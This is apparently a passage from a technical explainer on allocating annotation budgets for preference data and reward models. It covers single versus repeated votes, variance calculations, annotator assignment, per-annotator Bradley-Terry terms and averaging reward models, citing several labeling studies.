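Annotators' lasting tastes affect the variance more than either n or k does. If the 40 people from the earlier example, whose tastes have a standard deviation of 10 points, cast the 12,000 votes, the total standard deviation is about 1.6 points with one vote per comparison and 1.7 with three. With 400 people, it is about 0.7 and 0.8 points, respectively. Hiring more people therefore reduces the variance far more than changing the number of votes per comparison.

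### When are repeated votes worth it?

New comparisons may cost money even before anyone votes. If preparing one costs as much as c votes, the budget becomes B = n × (c + k), and k votes per comparison give a lower total variance than one vote when

c > k × t²/s²

With the values above and a fixed budget, three votes per comparison reduce the variance more than one if a new comparison costs more than 2.4 times as much as a vote. Skywork's developers estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per judgment, which puts this threshold between $0.24 and $1.65. Comparisons cost much less than that when users supply the prompts and a language model writes the responses, but they may cost more when experts have to write the prompts.

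When there are no more comparisons to label, extra votes on existing ones are the only way to reduce the assignment variance. They are most useful on rare topics. If a topic has 200 comparisons, the randomness of single votes gives its average a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. Collecting four votes on each comparison halves this. The extra 600 votes are 5% of a budget of 12,000, and taking them from common topics would raise the standard deviation there by less than 3%.

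The formula also applies only if the developer averages the votes. If the developer instead takes the majority of three votes, the assignment variance at equal cost is 2.9 times that of single votes when every comparison splits 60–40, and 0.9 times when every comparison splits 90–10.

Noise can also harm training in ways that a simple average doesn't capture. In *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014) simulated annotators who make independent mistakes. With 500 labels and annotators who were right 75% of the time, logistic regression did best with one label per example. Decision trees and nearest-neighbor classifiers did better with repeated labels, because they are flexible enough to learn individual mistakes.

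The advantage of labeling each item several times disappeared as the budget grew. For decision trees, labeling each item once became better at around 60,000 labels when annotators were 75% accurate, and at around 4,000 when they were 55% accurate. Repeated labels remained useful up to the largest budgets when annotators were moderately accurate, because a majority of a few near-random labels is still close to random.

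Reward models are flexible too, and many preference datasets have fewer than 60,000 labels. But reward models start from a pretrained language model and usually train on each comparison only once or a few times, which limits how many individual mistakes they can memorize. A developer therefore can't use the decision-tree budgets to locate the crossover for a reward model.

### Training experiments

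In *Clean or Annotate*, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) used text models to directly compare labeling 12,000 examples once each with labeling 4,000 examples three times each and taking the majority label. Both options use 12,000 labels. The table shows average scores over two or three models, each with three seeds. The last column gives the approximate standard deviation between seeds.

| Task | 12,000 × 1 | 4,000 × 3 | 10,000 × 1, then 1,000 relabeled | 12,000 with gold labels | Between seeds |
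|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 | 82.0 | 0.5 |
| Inference between sentences | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 | 59.6 | 0.5 |
| Sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 | 62.0 | 1.5 |
| Question answering | 28.6 | 26.9 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 4.5 |

Single labels gave scores 1.1 to 1.8 points higher. For question answering, the gap is small compared with the variation between seeds, but single labels gave higher scores in all 11 combinations of task and model. When the number of examples stayed the same, the datasets' gold labels, which usually combine three or five votes, improved scores by 0.5 to 1.5 points over single labels but cost several times as much.

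This experiment measured average performance, and nobody has shown that the choice with the best average performance also minimizes variation between redraws. The experiment changed two things at once, because it converted the repeated votes into majority labels. Soft labels might have lost less.

Chen and colleagues tested a compromise, shown in the relabeling column. They trained a model on 10,000 single labels, found the 1,000 examples with the highest loss, and bought two more votes on each. This beat single labels by 0.1 to 0.7 points and also beat relabeling random examples. For sentiment, 57% of the labels this method picked out differed from the gold label.

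On preference data, this method would favor the majority. Suppose annotators split 70–30 on every comparison and the model flags exactly the minority votes. If each flagged comparison gets two more votes and the majority of the three decides the label, only 51% would keep the minority label, and its share of all labels would fall from 30% to about 15%. This improves the data if disagreement is error, but it distorts the data for a developer who wants to know how divided people are.

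A developer can also spend the money on better annotators. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024), a high-quality label cost $1 and a weak one $0.10. Averaged over five classification tasks, buying only weak labels worked best for budgets of $64 or less, and buying only high-quality labels worked best for budgets above $1,024. Lin and colleagues found the opposite trend, in which buying many noisy labels worked better as the budget grew. One possible reason is that they simulated independent mistakes, while weak labels may share errors that don't average out.

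The closest experiments on reward models use simulated annotators. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) used an existing reward model to label responses, with mistakes more likely when two responses were close in quality. The experiments varied the error rate from 5% to 38% with 40,000 labels, and separately varied the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000. Bradley-Terry reward models did better than ordinary classifiers when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but got worse faster as errors increased. Because the experiments varied label quality and quantity separately, they don't show whether a fixed budget is better spent on more accurate labels or on more labels.

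Sun and colleagues also tried to make the labels more reliable without buying more of them, by comparing responses to different prompts. Such responses tend to differ more in quality, which makes the better one easier to identify. In their mathematical model, doubling the standard deviation of response quality raises the share of correct labels from 67% to 78%. Cross-prompt comparisons produced better reward models in the simulations, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar. But real people may find it much harder to compare a plan for Rome with advice about an email than to compare two plans for Rome.

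More comparisons help only if they add useful information. When Liu and colleagues built Skywork-Reward-V2, adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a small initial set barely improved the reward model, whereas adding curated pairs improved it steadily. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) offers a looser analogy from search. With the same total number of labels, marking one relevant passage for every query led to better rankings than marking four for a quarter of the queries. However, the extra labels for each query marked different passages rather than repeating a judgment.

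### Evaluation experiments

Labeling each item only once has stronger support when the goal is to decide which of two finished models is more accurate. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that, with a large enough budget, one label per item gives the best chance of picking the better of two binary classifiers. This result applies to reward models that predict which of two responses people prefer.

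A short calculation shows why. If labels are right with probability q and errors are independent of the models, a true accuracy gap of ε appears on average as a gap of (2q − 1) × ε. With majority labels from three annotators, the measured gap is larger by a factor of

1 + 2q(1 − q)

which is at most 1.5. Spending the same votes on three times as many items improves precision by √3, or about 1.73, so it is always the better choice by this measure. The full proof uses more exact bounds, and a numerical search over more than four billion parameter values found no exception at small budgets.

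Dorner and Hardt recommend considering several labels per item if unlabeled items are expensive, if the exact accuracy matters more than the ranking, or if labels are more often wrong on items where the better model is right. They also advise collecting several labels per item on a small initial sample to find unclear instructions. Their theorem assumes that annotators are drawn independently for each item, so it doesn't cover a small pool of annotators with strong shared tastes.

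In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested this question on machine translation. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems on 181 documents, with three translators judging each document. Riley and colleagues then simulated repeated studies by drawing from these ratings, and measured how often a second study ranked systems in the same order wherever the first had found a significant difference.

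For both languages, rating n documents once each gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. Each simulated study drew new documents as well as new ratings, so this result concerns the total variance. The formula predicts this advantage even if annotators contribute the same amount of variance in both designs.

Some measures do benefit from more ratings per item. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated two models and a group of human annotators, using distributions fitted to real ratings of offensive or toxic text. They kept items times ratings per item at 2,500. Fewer items with more ratings each worked better for detecting a difference in mean absolute error, while more items worked better for detecting which model came closer to the human average on more items.

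The reason is that a small error in an item's average rating changes each model's absolute error on that item but seldom changes which model is closer. However, the simulation also drew more outputs from each model when it drew more human ratings, so some of the benefit may come from the extra outputs, which don't require more annotators.

### Spreading the work

Developers can reduce variance without buying more votes by changing which annotators judge which items. The earlier example had a rare topic with 200 comparisons and a pool of 40 annotators whose tastes have a standard deviation of 10 points. The table shows how much these tastes alone make the topic's average vary, in percentage points.

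| Who judges the 200 comparisons | Redraw within the pool | Redraw with a new pool |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 10 | 10 |
| A random person for each comparison | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Each person judges exactly five | 0 | 1.6 |

Assigning items to annotators at random achieves nearly all of the benefit of balancing their workloads exactly within each topic. The 2.6 points from the randomness of single votes remain either way, so balancing is mainly worthwhile if the alternative is to hand out work in batches by subject.

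Riley and colleagues provide some evidence on assignment itself, since part of their study kept the documents fixed and changed which translators judged them. Having one translator judge every system's version of a document roughly doubled the chance of a stable English–German ranking of the systems, compared with assigning the versions freely, because a strict translator then marked down all systems alike. Preference comparisons already cancel out this kind of strictness.

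Equal workloads made the English–German rankings more stable, but the English–Chinese rankings were more stable when a few translators did most of the work. The English–Chinese translators agreed less about individual documents (average rank correlation 0.29) but more about the overall order of the systems (0.85), so it mattered little which of them did most of the work. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal workloads, together with training to reduce differences between people.

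### Accounting for who voted

Riley and colleagues also found that rescaling each translator's scores to the same mean and spread made rankings more stable, especially when workloads were unequal. A reward model can make a similar adjustment by adding terms for each annotator to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(annotator a prefers A to B) = σ(λₐ × (r(A) − r(B)) + θₐ × x)

Here λₐ measures how reliably the annotator follows the shared reward. As in BA-DPO, θₐ is the annotator's own taste for a feature such as length, and x indicates which response has that feature.

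Suppose Ana, who likes long answers, judges most of the travel questions. An ordinary model may learn that travel questions need long answers. A model with a taste term for each annotator can attribute part of that preference to Ana, provided she also judges other topics. This reduces the variance from reassigning items among the same annotators. If the taste terms have to average zero, the shared reward still includes the pool's average taste, which changes when the developer hires a new pool.

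The reliability term reduces the influence of careless votes. *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) shows that a developer can estimate reliability even with one label per item. Its algorithm trains a model on the raw labels and checks how often each annotator agrees with the model's predictions. It then trains again with more weight on the reliable annotators' labels, and repeats. The paper proves that if annotator quality exceeds a threshold, labeling many examples once is better than labeling fewer examples several times, and experiments on image datasets support this. The paper assumes that unlabeled examples are free, and credits Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) with showing that the better choice depends on what those examples cost.

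In this method, a label from someone who is right 90% of the time counts as 0.9 for the chosen answer and 0.1 for the other, if both answers are equally common. A label from someone who guesses counts as 0.5 for each, which would pull the two rewards together under the Bradley-Terry loss. Setting λₐ to zero avoids this by removing the label's effect on the reward.

Annotators with unusual tastes risk looking careless. Khetan and colleagues assume that every item has one correct answer, so an annotator who often disagrees with the model must be making mistakes. Applied to preferences, their method could make the reward model more stable by ignoring a minority's preferences.

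Annotator terms also need many labels from each person, which conflicts with spreading the work across many annotators. The *ResponseRank* experiments kept each annotator's comparisons together for a similar reason. With 18 labels per annotator, a developer can estimate a strong taste for length, but can hardly estimate a separate taste for each topic. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a method that learned each annotator's typical errors scored within 0.2 points of ordinary training on all three tasks they tried it on. They did not test whether it made results more stable across annotators.

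Soft labels cost nothing extra if the dataset already has several votes per comparison. If it has only one, the developer can still ask annotators how strong each preference is. MultiPref's annotators, for example, marked each preference as clear or slight. A slight preference could count as a label of 0.7 instead of 1, which would limit the effect of votes that another annotator would likely reverse.

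### Averaging reward models

Averaging the scores of M reward models trained on the same labels with different seeds divides the variance due to the seed by M but leaves the assignment variance unchanged. Averaging five of Eisenstein and colleagues' summary models would reduce the share of score variance specific to the fine-tuning seed from about 11% to about 2%. It would not remove any annotator preferences that all five models had learned.

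In the simple averaging example, splitting a fixed budget of B votes among M models, each trained on different people's votes, and averaging the models doesn't reduce the assignment variance. Each model gets B/M votes and has an assignment variance of M × s²/B. Averaging divides this by M, which gives s²/B, the same as one model trained on all the votes. Averaging might help more with flexible reward models, because each would memorize different people's mistakes, but each would also have less data to learn from.

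Comparing such separate models with models that differ only in their seeds can at least show on which topics the annotators matter most, and so where to buy more votes.
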